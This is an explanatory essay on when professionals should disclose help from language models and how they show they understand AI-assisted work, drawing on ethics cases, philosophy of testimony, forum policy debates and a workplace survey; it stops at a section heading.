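# Disclosing AI help in professional work: when to name a model and how to show that you understand the result

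## What does it mean to disclose AI help at work?

Disclosing AI help means telling whoever receives a piece of work that a language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, helped produce it. Colleagues, clients and editors now routinely receive such work, and they disagree about when the sender should say so. Some want to know about any use of a model, while others think a competent person who takes responsibility for the work doesn't need to mention it.

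In an ordinary case, a colleague sends round a twelve-page report on whether to change a supplier, with clear headings, a table of costs and a confident recommendation. The reader cannot tell whether the colleague spent a week comparing suppliers or typed two sentences into a model and forwarded the result after a glance. The reader needs to know, because someone has to decide whether to rely on the cost table or rebuild it. In *Why People Create AI "Workslop"*, Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026) use "workslop" to mean low-effort AI output that looks polished but leaves the thinking to the recipient. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reports that the researchers who coined the word described a reader who is first confused, then frustrated, and then starts to doubt that the sender thought about the matter.

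### Why polish tells the reader less than it did

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions. When someone requests a report, the model writes it one word or fragment at a time, predicting each from the request and the text so far. The person does not need to know the subject to get a report that reads well, but its content may be right, wrong or invented.

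Good prose used to take time to write, and it took longer if the writer did not know the subject. Economists call this a costly signal, which readers can trust because unqualified people find it hard to produce. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured one such signal on Freelancer.com, where clients post small coding jobs and workers reply with a short written proposal and a price. Before language models spread, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids that ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After language models spread, clients would pay far less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted success.

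The site launched its own tool for writing proposals in April 2023. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer then fell by 52%. It also fell for letters that workers wrote without the tool. Employers couldn't tell the two kinds apart, so people who still did the work themselves lost some of the credit for it. As letters became less informative, employers gave more weight to workers' past ratings. Total hiring and job completion did not measurably change in those months.

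*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar break in 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication in papers with no statistical trace of a model, but a worse chance in papers with such a trace. The detector checked only abstracts and would miss authors who edited heavily, and the data end in June 2024, so the result describes older models and perhaps less careful users. It still weakens editors' grounds for treating fluent writing as a sign that authors understand their work.

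### Three separate questions

The reader of the supplier report needs to find out whether a model helped produce it, whether someone takes responsibility for it, and whether that person understands it. People often take the answer to one of these questions as the answer to all three, but actual cases show that the answers can easily differ.

NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, a case from the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States, describes "Engineer A", who had strong technical skills but was a hesitant writer. The engineer had to give a client a groundwater report and a set of design plans after the mentor who used to review drafts had retired. A model drafted the report. The engineer checked its key facts against journal articles, searched for copied phrases and adjusted the wording, but did not tell the client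 about the model. The client found the introduction "exceptionally polished" and said the report seemed to have two authors. In this case, a competent person checked the text carefully and took responsibility for it without disclosing the model's help.

Engineer A, however, gave the AI-generated plans only a cursory look before putting a professional seal on them, which is how a licensed engineer formally takes responsibility. The client then found misaligned dimensions and discovered that the plans lacked safety features required by local regulations. Engineer A had taken responsibility for the plans without understanding them well enough to notice these problems, and the board judged this conduct unethical. It also faulted Engineer A's work on the report for uploading the client's private information without permission and leaving out technical citations.

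Professionals may also have to answer for their work later, by returning money. Newsday (2025) reported that Deloitte Australia agreed in 2025 to refund part of its 440,000 Australian dollar fee for a government report with apparent AI errors, including a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. The 237-page report was published in July, and a university researcher, Chris Rudge, later alerted the press to its invented references. According to Fortune (2025), only the corrected version disclosed that the firm had used a generative model. Earlier disclosure might have put readers on guard, but it would not have corrected the false references.

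People can also disclose AI use without understanding the result or taking responsibility for it. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees. One wanted colleagues to be able to explain their work instead of replying, "I dunno, [AI] generated it." That reply is candid about the model but disclaims both responsibility and understanding. Another employee resented receiving AI-generated documents labeled with a request to verify them.

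An essay in Fortune (2026) recalls a message that Vanderbilt University sent its students after a shooting in Michigan. The message was about the importance of taking care of each other, and a line in tiny type credited the paraphrase to ChatGPT. Although the university had disclosed its use of a model, students objected because they thought nobody had bothered to reflect. The university soon apologized and opened an ethics investigation.

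Even when no AI is involved, the person responsible for a piece of work may not be the one who understands it. An executive who reads out a speech she has never seen is responsible for every word of it, and a junior analyst may understand every figure in a report that only his manager signs.

Not mentioning a model is weak evidence that someone doesn't understand the result. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026) reports on 52 complete survey responses, mostly from heavy AI users in the researchers' own networks, so its results suggest possibilities but can't measure how common they are. One respondent credited AI with clarifying their thinking but was wary of saying so because of the stigma. Another had checked the output but felt no ownership of it: "I reviewed, I looked, I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." That review would have satisfied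 the "human in the loop" rule at many workplaces, which requires a person to review AI output before anyone acts on it.

### Disclosure, attribution, citation and accountability

*Disclosure* means saying that a model helped, and perhaps briefly what it did and how much. *Attribution* is narrower and means identifying which words, code or ideas came from the model. In the supplier report, writing "I used Claude for this" is disclosure, and adding that Claude wrote the section on risks is attribution.

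*Citing a model* means naming it and its version in a reference, note or tag, as one would name a source or a piece of laboratory equipment. In USACH's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the journals of the University of Santiago, Chile, require authors who used a chatbot to give its name, version, model and origin and explain how they used it. This information can fit on a single line. In *Authorship without writing*, a paper on research ethics, Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) state that ChatGPT version 5 helped to format one box and that they used AI for nothing else.

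*Accountability* means that a person answers for the work and bears the consequences if it is wrong, whether or not a notice discloses the AI help. Under the Chilean rule, human authors remain fully responsible for whatever the chatbot contributed, including its accuracy. Choudhuri and colleagues' reason for keeping accountability with people is that a person can take responsibility for an outcome and repair a damaged relationship, and an AI system may not be able to. Understanding the work is separate from being accountable for it. Some writers call a contributor's ability to justify and defend a particular claim "authorial warrant".

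### How much the model did

"I used AI" can mean anything from having a model fix a comma to sending a model's finished product after barely looking at it. A rough scale sorts these uses by how much of the substance comes from the model.

| Use | What the model supplies | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Spelling, grammar and punctuation | All of the thinking and nearly all of the wording |
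| Editing | Clearer or shorter versions of existing sentences | Supplies the content and chooses among the versions |
| Drafting | Prose built from notes, data or instructions | Supplies the material and the main points, checks the text |
| Analysis | Sources, calculations, comparisons or a recommendation | Frames the problem and judges whether the answer holds |
| Agent work | Almost everything: the system plans the steps, uses files and software, and returns a finished product | Sets the goal and the limits, accepts or rejects the result |

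The boundaries between these steps are unclear. Walther, writing for the Wharton School, describes a graphic designer who gets first concepts from a model and reworks them extensively, and asks when the result becomes "AI-assisted" enough to mention. Counting words doesn't answer this, because a model can rephrase every sentence of the supplier report without changing its reasoning, or introduce one wrong assumption about delivery costs that reverses the recommendation.

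A high place on the scale also does not mean that the person contributed little. Wei and colleagues asked people whether they could have done particular tasks without AI. For the task that felt most their own, 42% answered "definitely yes", compared with 63% for the task they disowned. The disowned tasks were more often routine emails, lookups and formatting. Respondents felt that work was theirs when they had directed it, and one compared this to supervising a paralegal. But a person can feel that work is theirs without being able to judge the result, and a small survey of enthusiasts cannot show how often the two go together.

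### How many people use AI at work

The polling company Gallup asks American employees every quarter about their use of AI at work. Kemp (2026), in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, reported from a February survey of 23,717 employees that half used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, the first time the figure had reached that level. By August, it was 53%, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Between February and August, the share who used AI at least a few times a week rose from 28% to 32%, and daily use rose from 13% to 16%. Daily use is highest in technology (44%), finance (29%) and professional services (24%), and ranges from 8% to 17% in other industries.

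The headline figure includes someone who used a chatbot three times last year, so the weekly figure is the better guide to how often a colleague's work is likely to have involved a model. All of these figures rely on what employees tell pollsters. Admitting AI use to a pollster is easier than admitting it to a manager, and some users hide it at work.

Most of this use involves words and information. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that, among AI users in the second quarter, 51% used it for writing and editing, 49% for search or research, 39% for general problem-solving, and 16% each for coding and automation. Gallup's writing and editing category includes everything from correction to full drafting, so the survey does not measure how much of the substance came from models. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) finds that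 frequent users say they now spend less time searching and writing, and that most report no change in mental effort. In August, only 26% of employees said that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI.

### The older customs behind the argument

Without settled rules, people argue from customs they already know, and these point in different directions.

Disclosing AI help can be a way of thanking a helper, as authors do when they acknowledge a copyeditor or a colleague who read a draft. Such thanks don't make readers think less of the author. The editor of the philosophy journal *Ethics* applied this custom to models in draft guidelines, which the philosophy news site Daily Nous published as *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*. An author who used ChatGPT only to edit would say so in the acknowledgements, with the date. On this view, even light use should be acknowledged,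 although writers rarely acknowledge spellcheckers.

The same editor drew on the custom of citing sources. Authors should put text they borrow from a model in quotation marks, as they would if a person had written it. This gives credit and shows where the words came from. But quoting a model is less helpful than quoting a book to a reader who wants to check a claim, because the model may answer the same request differently later. A fact that came from a model still needs its own source.

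Ghostwriting supports the opposite conclusion. According to the *Fortune* essay, also carried by Stuff (2026), books typically credit the ghostwriter only indirectly, perhaps as a friend in the acknowledgements, and the client takes ownership of the text. By analogy, a manager could sign a memo written by a model without disclosing it, provided she accepts every word as her own. Whether the analogy holds depends on what the audience expects. A forum essay, *The Ethics of AI-Assisted Creative Work*, contrasts the ghostwritten memoir with *Shy Girl*, a novel that the writer Olivie Blake praised before she heard that AI may have been involved. The essay objects that she had been judging the wrong kind of thing. A reader who takes a model's memo as evidence of a colleague's own analysis is in much the same position.

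Science has long been stricter about hidden writers. In January 2026, Ch. Mahmood Anwar asked in a guest post on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, whether submitting an article drafted largely by a model, without saying so, is a new form of ghost authorship. Even in the ghostwriting trade, the agency Gotham Ghostwriters advises writers and clients to tell each other about their use of AI.

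The last custom is signing off a subordinate's work. Hurshman and colleagues compare some uses of a model to the role of a senior author, who may guide a project and vouch for its integrity without writing any of it. In engineering, NSPE lets engineers seal work that others prepared only if they were in "responsible charge" of it, which means active involvement from conception to completion. Reviewing finished drawings does not qualify. NSPE's board likens a model to an intern whose suggestions the engineer must question and understand. Unlike a model, however, an intern can be held to account for a careless figure and has a reputation to lose, so whoever signs off a model's work bears more of the responsibility.

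A professional who signs off on work must understand it well but has to disclose very little about how it was produced. The board concluded that Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the model unless the contract required it. But in its discussion, the board also reasoned from the custom of crediting contributors, found that AI had "fundamentally shaped" both the report and the plans, and said that this warranted disclosure.

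## How does relying on a model differ from passing off its output as your own reasoning?

Relying on a model means letting its output affect what you conclude. Passing off its output means presenting it so that readers mistake it for your own reasoning. If you tell your manager that a forecast came from Claude and that nobody has checked it, you are relying on the model completely without passing off its output. You can pass off even a single sentence from a model if it expresses confidence you never had.

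Some writers distinguish relying on a model from passing off its output as one's own by asking what readers may assume when a person tells them something, while others ask what the person can explain and defend.

### The argument that model text is not testimony

Testimony, in the sense that philosophers use, is a statement that listeners may take as what the speaker believes and will answer for. It includes evidence in court, but also a colleague's remark that the printer is broken. A writer who posts as TsviBT applied the idea to language models in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. ("LLM" stands for large language model.) The argument has four steps:

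1. Readers care about a person's words, but they care even more about the thinking that produced them.
2. Text from a model, as of 2025, has no such thinking behind it.
3. Model text therefore cannot do the job that a person's text does in communication.
4. People should therefore not share it as if someone had written it, and readers should not read it that way.

TsviBT argues that how a text was produced matters even when the words are identical, because readers do more than take in its contents. They remember who has been right about which subjects, and trust those people more when time is short. They ask what a term means, which possibilities the writer rejected and where the writer feels least sure. They also expect the writer to keep thinking about the matter and to correct the claim if it turns out to be wrong. If two colleagues send identical supplier reports, one after a week of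 comparing suppliers and the other after typing two sentences into a model, only the first can meet these expectations, even if every figure in the report is right.

TsviBT also doubts that anyone has a good reason to share model text. If it contains something surprising, a sender who hasn't investigated doesn't know enough to pass it on, and one who has could write something better. If nothing in it is surprising, there is little point in sending it. TsviBT therefore asks people to send the prompt, the instructions they typed, instead of the result. One commenter replied that some output depends on a long exchange with the model, which a reader couldn't recreate from a prompt. The argument also depends on people who understand a subject being able to write about it well. The engineer in the previous section's ethics case understood groundwater but struggled to write. TsviBT would rather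 read such a person's clumsy draft than a model's version of it, but a paying client may prefer the model's version.

TsviBT accepts that the essay's objection weakens as a person changes more of the text. The objection also applies more to some kinds of writing than others, as another commenter showed with two imaginary posts. One disproves the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, by giving a 2,000-digit number that anyone can easily check. The other presents Vietnam veterans' own accounts of human rights abuses, gathered in nursing homes. If a model wrote both posts, the number would still be just as valuable, but the accounts would be worthless. Most work documents contain both kinds of material. A reader can redo the sums in a supplier report, but has to take the author's word that the supplier's managers seemed evasive during a visit.

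The second step drew the most criticism. Several commenters pointed out that models do investigate and correct their own mistakes. TsviBT replied that models still lack the deeper processes by which people form new concepts. Philosophers have not settled the matter either. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, ask whether chatbots can assert anything and find weighty considerations on both sides. Another commenter argued that the dispute makes little difference because, even if a model has a mind, its text is not the sender's testimony.

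Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reach a similar conclusion from the idea of responsibility. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats asserting something as an action. Someone who asserts that an object is made entirely of copper commits to defending the claim with reasons and to accepting that the object conducts electricity. A two-year-old who says the house is on fire, without understanding that this is a reason to leave, has not really asserted it. In Sparrow and Flenady's view, nobody can hold a machine responsible for its output. They conclude that a machine cannot assert anything, and that its output gives people a reason to believe something only if at least one person accepts responsibility for that output.

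This seems too strong as a claim about evidence, since a long record of accurate answers is some reason to believe the next one. But it clarifies what a person adds by adopting a model's sentence. TsviBT's view is that the sentence came from nobody and remains a poor substitute for a person's own words, while on Sparrow and Flenady's account a person can make it count by accepting responsibility for it, as an executive does with a speech that someone else drafted.

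### When someone else wrote the sentence

LessWrong's moderators drew on TsviBT's essay when they revised the forum's rules in March 2026, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, but they left out the disputed step about minds. For their purposes, it is enough that the author did not produce the text.

People usually object to plagiarism because it steals credit, but the moderators point out that it also misinforms readers about what the author believes. Suppose a reader asks an author, "Why are you so confident about this?" The author rereads the sentence, realizes that a model wrote it, and finds that they aren't that confident, but the reader has already relied on the certainty it expressed.

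This can happen even when a model only edits. An analyst might write that delivery "will probably take about three weeks", ask a model to tighten the paragraph, and get back "delivery takes three weeks", which removes the doubt. The moderators warn that models often rephrase, add qualifiers or swap words in ways that change the meaning, and that authors tend to miss these changes because a model's typical style leads them to skim.

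Raemon, another moderator, gave a different reason for the policy. He worries less about false statements of belief than about what he calls implicit vouching. By publishing a text, an author vouches that each statement in it is interesting and worth including in the conversation, whether or not it is the author's own opinion. On this view, a person can let readers down with accurate text that they fully endorse. For example, a model asked for a supplier report may add six correct paragraphs about the history of the industry. A colleague who forwards the report implies that those paragraphs are worth reading, even though nobody decided that they were.

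The moderators' version explains most clearly what is wrong with passing off a model's output, because it identifies the false belief the reader is left with. It also implies that the reader is not misled when the author holds each claim as confidently as the text states it. LessWrong still requires authors to label text that a model wrote or substantially edited.

### Warrant for each claim

In *When disclosure rules are not enough*, Mirończuk (2026) argues that disclosure only records that someone used a model, while responsible authorship requires authorial warrant, meaning that authors must be able to understand, justify and defend each claim in their own contribution. He gives the example of an author who states, "I used model X to suggest citations." Readers can't tell from this whether the author read the suggested works or knows why they support the argument. A longer statement might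 describe the author's checks, but it still would not establish that the author understood the result.

To pass the practical test, an author must be able to reconstruct the reasoning behind a claim without treating the model's output as sufficient justification. An author who can only answer "the model recommended it" fails. Passing does not make an author responsible in every sense, because someone can understand a claim and still refuse to correct it when it proves wrong. Mirończuk calls warrant a necessary basis for taking responsibility, but only part of it.

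He separates two ways of handing work to a model. *Routine delegation* covers tasks that do not ordinarily affect the substance of the author's judgment, such as formatting, language editing or mechanically collecting references. *Cognitive delegation* occurs when the author uses the output as a basis for choosing, interpreting, deciding or justifying something, so that the output shapes what the work claims or how it supports those claims.

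Mirończuk's main example of the difference between routine and cognitive delegation is a search for sources. The delegation is routine if a researcher asks a model for a list of candidates, assesses each one and doesn't assume that the list is complete. It is cognitive if the researcher lets the model determine which sources matter. The same program may have produced the same list in both cases, so neither the tool nor the type of task determines which kind of delegation has taken place. The table applies his distinction to the supplier report.

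| Task given to the model | Routine delegation | Cognitive delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding suppliers | It lists 20 firms, and the author assesses each and looks for others | It names the best three, and the author considers only those |
| Preparing costs | It arranges the author's figures in a table | It decides which costs to count, and the author accepts the total |
| Reading customer reviews | It sorts them by date | It reports that quality is declining, and the author builds the argument on that |
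| Planning the report | It turns the author's outline into headings | It proposes that the real issue is delivery risk, and the author adopts that question |

Mirończuk allows cognitive delegation if the author checks the result in a way that suits the task. An author who uses a model to edit prose should compare the versions to see whether the meaning has changed. Code should be reviewed and tested, and its results compared with reference data. An author who accepts a model's interpretation of data should consider other interpretations. Framing is especially hard to check, because a model that supplies the question also influences what will count as evidence for an answer. For example, if a model frames the choice between two suppliers as a question of delivery risk, the author may verify every delivery figure and never notice that the cheaper supplier makes worse parts.

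An author also doesn't need to be able to produce the result without help. A manager who can't program can still be justified in making a claim based on a cost calculator that a model wrote, if she knows what it is meant to calculate, has tested it on past orders with known costs and can explain why its results support her conclusion. A stricter rule would rule out using any tool that does something people can't do themselves, along with most work with specialists.

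Mirończuk's distinction addresses a difficulty that journal editors described in *Algorithmic scholarship and academic evaluation* (2026). They agreed that people must remain accountable for their work, but struggled to say where assistance becomes delegation. One remarked that correcting grammar with AI feels very different from drafting an argument with it. Mirończuk would ask them to look at what the author did with the output. But an editor can't see this in a manuscript, so they have to ask the author, who may not be sure.

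His own paper shows how unclear the boundary can be. Its AI statement lists language editing and translation support, but also generating counterarguments and finding implicit assumptions. A good counterargument can change what an author concludes, so some of this may count as cognitive delegation by his definition. He says that he evaluated all of it and takes full responsibility. He acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the practices he recommends help authors keep their warrant.

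### Answering for one's own part

If the demand for warrant applied to a whole document, it would disqualify many human authors. The philosopher Neil Levy made this point about science before Mirończuk, in *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2024). The Committee on Publication Ethics, an influential body that advises journals, maintains that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for the work. Levy agrees that AI tools can't take responsibility, but argues that human authors often can't either. In a clinical trial with specialists at many sites, the statistician may not understand the biology, and the doctors who recruited the patients may be unable to judge the statistics. Often no one, including the lead author, can answer for the intellectual content of the whole paper.

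Levy sees three options for journals. They could stop requiring responsibility, but might then have to accept AI systems as authors. They could enforce the requirement strictly, which would exclude many people they now credit and leave some papers with no author at all. Or they could require each author to make a significant contribution and be accountable for that contribution alone. Levy considers this the smallest change from current practice. It would also still exclude AI systems, which can't take responsibility even for part of a paper. Mirończuk develops this last option, often called local answerability, by asking for warrant only for the claims in a person's own contribution.

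If each author answers only for their own part of a paper, some problems may have no one to answer for them. *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* (2026) says it is unrealistic to hold every author accountable for everything, but at least some authors must make sure that questions about any part of the work are investigated and resolved. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) reject dropping responsibility altogether. Someone has to answer for the work if nobody can reproduce the data or an image looks fabricated.

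Contributors can divide responsibility for a report only if a person answers for each part. A colleague in finance who supplies the currency forecast for the supplier report can defend that forecast. If a model supplies it, the author has to take responsibility for it or tell readers that nobody has.

### Ghostwriters, experts and calculators

Many people accept ghostwriting, which seems to count against both accounts. Few listeners feel deceived when a politician reads out a speech that an aide wrote. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) notes that ghostwriting is common in political speeches, autobiographies and some academic fields, such as medicine. But in science, objections to ghostwriting and similar practices led to formal criteria for authorship.

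Defenders of the testimony argument can accept the comparison with ghostwriters. One commenter on TsviBT's essay thought that nearly the same complaint would apply to someone who hired a ghostwriter to expand a rough draft, but that this had never been a problem because ghostwriters cost so much more than a model. A politician's ghostwritten speech is also acceptable because listeners want to know what she will commit to, and she commits to it by saying it. They do not usually treat the speech as evidence that she worked out the economics herself, whereas a manager who asks an analyst for a recommendation does want evidence that the analyst worked it out.

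A second objection is that people constantly repeat what experts tell them without knowing the reasons. Alexander Bird and Alison Hills discuss an example of this by Jennifer Lackey in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge* (2024). Matilda, a cancer specialist, is away when a patient's scans arrive. A competent medical student reviews them and tells her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda then gives the patient this diagnosis. It is correct and the student is reliable, so Matilda arguably knows it. Lackey still thinks she should not assert it, because a specialist ought to be able to explain, at least partly, the diagnosis she gives. Carter and Gordon agree in *Norms of Assertion* (2011) that something is missing in such cases, and identify it as understanding rather than knowledge.

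Bird and Hills disagree with Lackey. They describe a blood specialist whose laboratory sends her only the result when a test is straightforward, and the full data when it is not. She tells a patient that he is anaemic without having seen any data, and she does nothing wrong. Reviewing the data would take time and lead to the same answer. They argue that science and medicine could not function if experts had to assess everything themselves before repeating it.

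Bird and Hills do find a duty to have reasons of one's own in another of Lackey's cases. A NASA manager who has neglected his job of monitoring the space shuttle is called before Congress to explain the Challenger disaster. He repeats the one thing a colleague told him that morning, that a seal failed at liftoff. Bird and Hills compare him with an engineer who testifies about the design of a nuclear plant and mentions the same seal as an example, also on colleagues' word. The committee could reasonably feel cheated by the manager but not by the engineer, because it had asked the manager to use his expertise on exactly this question, while the engineer mentioned the seal only in passing. Bird and Hills conclude that the duty comes from what one has agreed to provide, not simply from being an expert.

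This also explains why people don't object to calculators. An accountant who reports a total has agreed to choose the right figures and interpret the result, but nobody expects her to add them by hand. Calculators are also reliable for all the sums people give them. The blood specialist's arrangement works for a similar reason, because the laboratory, which may use an automated system, sends her the cases it cannot handle reliably. A general-purpose model has no built-in way to pass difficult questions to the right person. TsviBT complained in 2025 that models, unlike most people, seldom admit that they do not know something. To the extent that this is still true, users have to work out for themselves which answers need checking.

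### Standing behind text that a model edited

Neel Nanda, an AI researcher who posts on LessWrong, raised the hardest objection for its moderators. He often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to a model along with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result until he is happy with it. He would cut anything the model added that misrepresented him. In the discussion under *New LessWrong Editor!*, he proposed letting authors declare that they stand by a piece as much as if they had written it themselves.

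A moderator answered, "I basically don't trust people to correctly make this call." New users often include such assurances in posts that are largely poor model text, and experienced users have made the same mistake, though less often. When Nanda asked why the policy mattered if the moderators did not trust authors, a moderator said that his proposed declaration was roughly the standard they had in mind, but that the moderators had been surprised by how badly people judge whether they meet it.

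The two sides agree on more than they first seemed to. Another reply told Nanda that the result is fine if he wouldn't worry about a reader asking why he is so confident of a claim. The moderators also found nothing wrong with the four posts he had offered as examples. They disagreed with him about whether an author's own assurance is enough. Their view comes from reading many submissions, including poor ones every day, but they did not measure how often authors misjudge themselves.

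*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller et al., 2025) tested whether people remember what a model contributed. The researchers asked 184 participants for five short ideas on each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and gave them a chatbot for half of the problems. Participants then wrote a sentence about each idea, again sometimes with the chatbot. About a week later, they saw 40 of their sentences mixed with 20 new ones and had to say where each idea and each sentence had come from.

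Participants remembered an idea's source best when they had done everything themselves. Their odds of identifying it correctly were 95% lower when the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence, and 86% lower when they had supplied the idea and used the chatbot for the sentence. Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so a 95% drop would take someone who is right 95% of the time down to about 49%. Participants also overestimated their accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

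The experiment only partly supports the moderators. It shows that people are bad at remembering who did what, especially when they have worked on the same point with a model, as Nanda does. This makes a late disclosure unreliable, but it doesn't show that the author lacks good reasons for the claim, because a person can forget where an idea came from and still be able to defend it.

Skulmowski (2024), in *Placebo or Assistant?*, proposes two effects to describe how people misjudge or misreport their share of the work. The *placebo effect* occurs when users overestimate their own ability during or after help from an AI system. This effect bears on warrant because an analyst who has just received a fluent explanation may think she could give it herself, and discover otherwise only when someone asks her to. The *ghostwriter effect* occurs when users know that an AI system contributed but do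 not disclose it.

The second term comes from Draxler and colleagues, who ran experiments with 30 and 96 people. Participants used GPT-3, a model released in 2020, to produce postcards in their own names. They generally didn't feel that they owned or had authored the model's text, but they often didn't credit the model. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. When they believed the ghostwriter was a person, they were more willing to say that the text belonged to the ghostwriter, and the gap between whom they saw as the owner and whom they named as the author was wider. So people also withhold credit from ghostwriters they believe are human. However, few people expect a postcard to list its contributors, and the experiments took place before major journals adopted rules on crediting AI.

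*AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) summarizes the ghostwriter effect as users playing down the model's contribution because it has faded into the background of their minds. Skulmowski's definition, by contrast, is that users know about the contribution and don't disclose it. Keeping notes would help users who have forgotten what the model contributed, but not those who deliberately stay silent.

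### An analyst recommends entering a market

Suppose an analyst works for a company that makes water filters, and her manager asks whether it should start selling in Portugal. She asks a model, which recommends doing so because demand there has grown for three years and the company's existing safety certificate is valid there. She could report this to her manager in three ways.

*"The model suggests that we enter, and I have not checked it."* The manager learns that the model recommended entering and that nobody vouches for the recommendation. He learns little about Portugal, but he knows how much work remains. The analyst has accurately reported what the model produced, without making any claim of her own about the market. Her work may still be poor if he wanted an analysis, since he could have asked the model himself.

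When the analyst says, *"I checked the demand figures and the certificate, and I conclude that we should enter,"* she takes responsibility for two facts and for the step from those facts to the recommendation. Her manager can ask where the figures came from and why they are enough. If she can answer, the conclusion is hers to assert, even though the model produced it first. Her check may still be incomplete, because the model supplied the two facts, and confirming them would not reveal an omission such as competitors or shipping costs. But she has told her manager what she checked, so he can notice what is missing.

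An employee who tells her manager "I conclude that we should enter" without understanding why misleads him, even if the recommendation is right and she sincerely believes it. He will assume that she has weighed the evidence and can explain her decision, because that is what he asked her to do. Both assumptions are false. If he asks whether the advice would change if demand stopped growing, she has to go back to the model. Adding "with help from AI" would not correct the statement, since he would still assume that she had judged the help she received.

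The analyst is in a similar position to the NASA manager, whom the committee had asked for his own expertise. If her own manager had only wanted the model's recommendation, she could have passed it on without understanding it, as long as she said it came from the model.

Suppose the manager asks a second analyst for an independent opinion. The second analyst consults the same model and also reports, "I conclude that we should enter." The manager believes that two people have reached the same view separately. TsviBT describes the same problem with gossip. David decides that a group should shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, without realizing that Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve. Even if both analysts check the demand figures and the certificate and can defend every step, they might still share an omission that came from the model. The manager can discount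 their agreement only if he knows that they both used the same model.

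## What do colleagues expect to be told, and why do some reject the duty?

Many people who receive AI-assisted work worry about whether the sender has read it. When Choudhuri and colleagues asked Microsoft employees what they expect of coworkers who use AI, far more of them mentioned checking the output than disclosing the use of AI. A small group rejected the idea that anyone owes them disclosure at all.

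### How the Microsoft researchers asked

The researchers first invited 200 employees to be interviewed and chose 22 of the 35 who volunteered, aiming for a mix of professions, experience and AI use. In interviews of about an hour, they asked for stories about great coworkers and great AI tools, and about bad experiences with both. Interviewees also talked about what coworkers owe each other when they share AI-assisted work, so the researchers added a question about this to a survey that mostly asked people to rate the qualities of a good coworker.

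The researchers invited 20,000 employees to take the survey in July and August 2026, and 2,146 responded. They kept 1,534 responses after removing people who answered too few questions, rushed or failed an attention check. One optional question asked for good and bad professional practice "when a coworker uses AI on work that reaches you." It drew 1,018 answers, and the researchers could classify 991 of them. The percentages below are shares of those 991 people.

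Two researchers approved a list of the points that came up. Three models from different companies separately classified every answer, and a classification counted only if at least two agreed. The median score was 0.94 on a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The models applied the list consistently, but they could still have misclassified an answer in the same way. Many people raised several points, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

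| Theme | What people raised | People | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sending the work | Read and verify it | 630 | 63.6% |
| | Be able to judge it and answer for it | 216 | 21.8% |
| | Challenge the model instead of deferring to it | 165 | 16.6% |
| | Have an accountable person check it, as thoroughly as the stakes require | 87 | 8.8% |
| | Keep your own voice | 59 | 6.0% |
| What to say with it | Say that AI helped, and how much | 118 | 11.9% |
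| | Say what you checked | 48 | 4.8% |
| | Say how much thought the work has had or needs | 17 | 1.7% |
| Costs to the recipient | Don't turn your saved effort into the reader's work | 187 | 18.9% |
| | Signs that nobody reviewed the text damage trust | 149 | 15.0% |
| | A "please verify" label is no substitute for checking | 14 | 1.4% |
| Conditions for using AI | Fit the work to its project and audience | 96 | 9.7% |
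| | Don't automate relationships or profile coworkers | 58 | 5.9% |
| | Stay within what you can competently judge | 48 | 4.8% |
| | Protect confidential material and use approved tools | 32 | 3.2% |
| Outside the four themes | Rejected or reversed the duty to disclose | 50 | 5.0% |

### What people asked for

People used "verifying" to mean comparing claims with sources and data, or running code to see whether it works. One asked about colleagues who send text they haven't read, "If they didn't take the time to read it, why should I?" The 216 people in the second row expected the sender not only to read the work but to understand it well enough to explain it. "If you don't understand it, don't share it," one wrote. This expectation is close to what Mirończuk calls authorial warrant.

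Others were annoyed by colleagues who treated the model as an authority. One respondent, whose field was law, described a coworker who argued with them using a legal analysis produced by a model. Another complained about colleagues who answer a request for code review with a generic AI review, which the person asking could have run themselves.

People who wanted disclosure often treated it as ordinary courtesy, and one compared it to saying "I googled the answer." Some also wanted the sender to say which claims they had checked and what was still unresolved. Seventeen said that rough AI output was fine if it was honestly labeled. For example, the maker of a prototype could say that it was "vibe-coded" (a model wrote the code from plain-language instructions) and what they would test next. One interviewee thought that managers had a similar duty to say how many hours of thought they expect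 when they assign work.

### Why 11.9% is not the level of support for disclosure

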